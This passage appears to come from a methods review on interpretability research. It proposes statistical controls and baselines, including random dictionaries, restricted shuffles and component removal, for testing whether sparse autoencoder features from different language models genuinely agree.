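In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved GPT-2's activations along different directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. SAE feature directions always had a larger effect than evenly spread random directions, which mostly miss the part of the space where activations vary. Compared with random directions that matched the activations' covariance, SAE directions had a larger effect for some SAEs and a smaller one for others. Much of their apparent advantage over random directions was therefore due to a weak baseline.

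*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) addresses the same problem by using other decoder directions from the same SAE as a control. Like the shuffled-pair baseline, this control uses learned directions.

The choice of covariance could decide the result. Activations seem to be much more concentrated than decoder directions, so random directions that match the activation covariance might reach an RSA score of 0.2 or more. Real dictionaries might then score no higher than the random ones simply because real decoder directions are less concentrated.

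A fair test would therefore also include random dictionaries that match the covariance of the real decoder directions. The earlier estimate of their RSA score is about 0.01. If real dictionaries did not score higher than these, pairing would be enough to explain the published score.

Matching the covariance of the activations also doesn't reproduce any clusters in them. Lee and Heimersheim point out that real activations are probably more clustered than samples from a bell curve. They tried using the difference between two real activations as a direction, and this had almost the same effect on GPT-2 as the covariance-matched directions. Making a dictionary from such differences would test whether clusters in the activations could produce the agreement without an SAE learning any directions.

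Researchers could save computation by using simple thresholds instead of training an encoder. They would need some threshold because about half of all random directions have a positive activation on any given token (*SAE-Audit*, 2026). For a test of pairing, each random feature should have its own threshold, set so that it fires as often as one of the real features. A single threshold for the whole dictionary is not enough. When *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) applied one to a random dictionary, the average number of active features was close to the SAE's, but the median was less than half the average, and 11% of the features never fired in the sample.

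Random dictionaries put through the same pairing step would probably lose most of their pairs to the filters, because their activation correlations would be low. The researchers would need to report how many pairs survived and compare real and random pairs with similar correlations. They could also run two random dictionaries on the same model. Because the activation spaces would match exactly, this test would show roughly how much agreement pairing can create under ideal conditions.

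### Checks on other sources of agreement

Comparing two randomised networks would also help. As Shi and colleagues explain, this kind of control removes the model's training but keeps the dictionary-learning procedure. If each network has its own random embeddings, the RSA score for a whole layer should be near 0.

Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of 0 for unrelated random networks that processed the same random numbers. Two randomised language models could agree more when they process the same text, because words repeat and appear in regular combinations.

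**Pairing features on one set of texts and testing them on another** would remove accidental matches. Many features fire only a few times in a sample of 22,500 tokens, so some pairs that correlate highly in that sample will not do so on new text. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses a similar split, choosing a network's layer on one set of images and reporting its RSA score on another.

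With SAE features, the split can only test the pairs, because the geometric scores depend on decoder weights, which are the same for every text. The researchers could keep a pair only if the two features were also each other's best match on the new texts. This would reduce noise but not the effect of shared activations, because the two models' activations should correspond on the new texts too.

A stricter test would check whether paired features have similar effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) did this for features matched between SAEs trained with different seeds on the same vision model. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of the matched pairs passed, compared with almost none of the control pairs. Many matches may therefore be poor even between two dictionaries of one model.

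**Restricted permutations** would correct for cases where several features respond to the same word. An ordinary shuffle separates these features, so its baseline excludes the agreement they create. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups when rows are not independent. For the emotion features, such a shuffle could give the four "pain" features the partners of the four "free" features, but it would keep each set of four together. The word counts for Pythia-70m allow roughly 35,000 such rearrangements. If repeated words alone produce an RSA score of about 0.19, as estimated earlier, the published score of 0.46 would have to exceed 0.19 rather than 0.

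A similar shuffle could test whether the largest axis reflects firing frequency. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffled word categories only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other properties. For SAEs, researchers could shuffle pairs only among features that fire about equally often. If the SVCCA score for shuffled pairs then rose from 0.009 to nearly 0.70, frequency would explain almost all of the published score for the Gemma-2 models.

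Beating a restricted shuffle does not show that the agreement comes from training. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffled words only among words of the same length, and every comparison, including those with an untrained network, beat all of its shuffles.

**Removing the leading component** is probably the easiest check, because it needs only the public SAEs and the existing pairs. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) did this before using RSA to compare language models with brain recordings, to test whether a few dominant components produced the score. A single shared component could account for the whole RSA score of 0.195 between the Gemma-2 models. If so, removing the leading component from both dictionaries should bring the score close to 0. If the score stayed at 0.15, most of the agreement would have to come from other components.

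Neighbourhood measures would avoid the many nearly perpendicular pairs that dominate RSA. For each feature in model A, researchers would find its ten nearest neighbours among the paired features, then count how many of those neighbours' partners are among the ten nearest to the feature's own partner in model B. With 3,300 pairs, the share expected to overlap by chance is 10/3,299, or about 0.003. With the 24 emotion features it is 10/23, or about 0.43, so small groups would need fewer neighbours. Researchers would also have to exclude features for the same word, which would otherwise make up many of the nearest neighbours.

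Lan and colleagues propose comparing concept groups against equally correlated features, which would show whether a shared theme adds anything to the agreement. They also suggest testing groups of unrelated keywords, after manually checking that each word belongs to a different category.

The distances between unrelated features are nearly equal, so a group of them could have a lower RSA score than a themed group even if both groups matched equally well. The control groups should therefore have a similar range of distances to the themed groups, as well as similar activation correlations.

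### Separating text statistics from other learning

A real dictionary could score higher on agreement than the random ones because both models had learned which words occur together. To test this, researchers could compare the dictionaries with co-occurrence vectors and also vary the training text. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses 25 small models with the same tokenizer and training recipe, five with different seeds for each of five collections of text or code. Researchers could train SAEs on such models and check whether dictionaries agree less when the models learned from different material.

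It would help to decide how to interpret the results before running any of these tests. The symbol-matching study specified in advance that its title claim would stand only if SAE features did significantly better than a random dictionary in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It concluded that the learned features did make the difference.

The table gives predictions for three explanations of the published agreement. The predictions are inferences from the mechanisms described here, not published ones. Under "random organisation", the models' activations correspond but the SAEs' directions are random. Under "text statistics", a feature's position depends on which words occur together. Under "other learning", it also depends on how the model uses the feature.

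| Test | Random organisation | Text statistics | Other learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dictionaries against random ones with the same covariance as the decoder directions | No higher | Higher | Higher |
| Two randomised networks | Near 0 | Above 0 only if the text affects the SAEs directly | Near 0 |
| Pairs confirmed on new texts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Shuffles that keep same-word features together | At most slightly above the baseline | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
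| Leading component removed | Same as random dictionaries | Higher than random dictionaries, unless the agreement is only about frequency | Higher than random dictionaries |
| Neighbourhood overlap without same-word features | Same as random dictionaries | Higher, mainly for words that occur together | Higher, including for words that rarely occur together |
| Concept groups against equally correlated features with similar distances | No clear difference | Concept groups higher | Concept groups higher |
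| Agreement with co-occurrence vectors | Low | About as high as between the models | Lower than between the models |
| Models trained on different texts | Depends on how well the activations correspond | Much lower if word statistics differ | Partly preserved |
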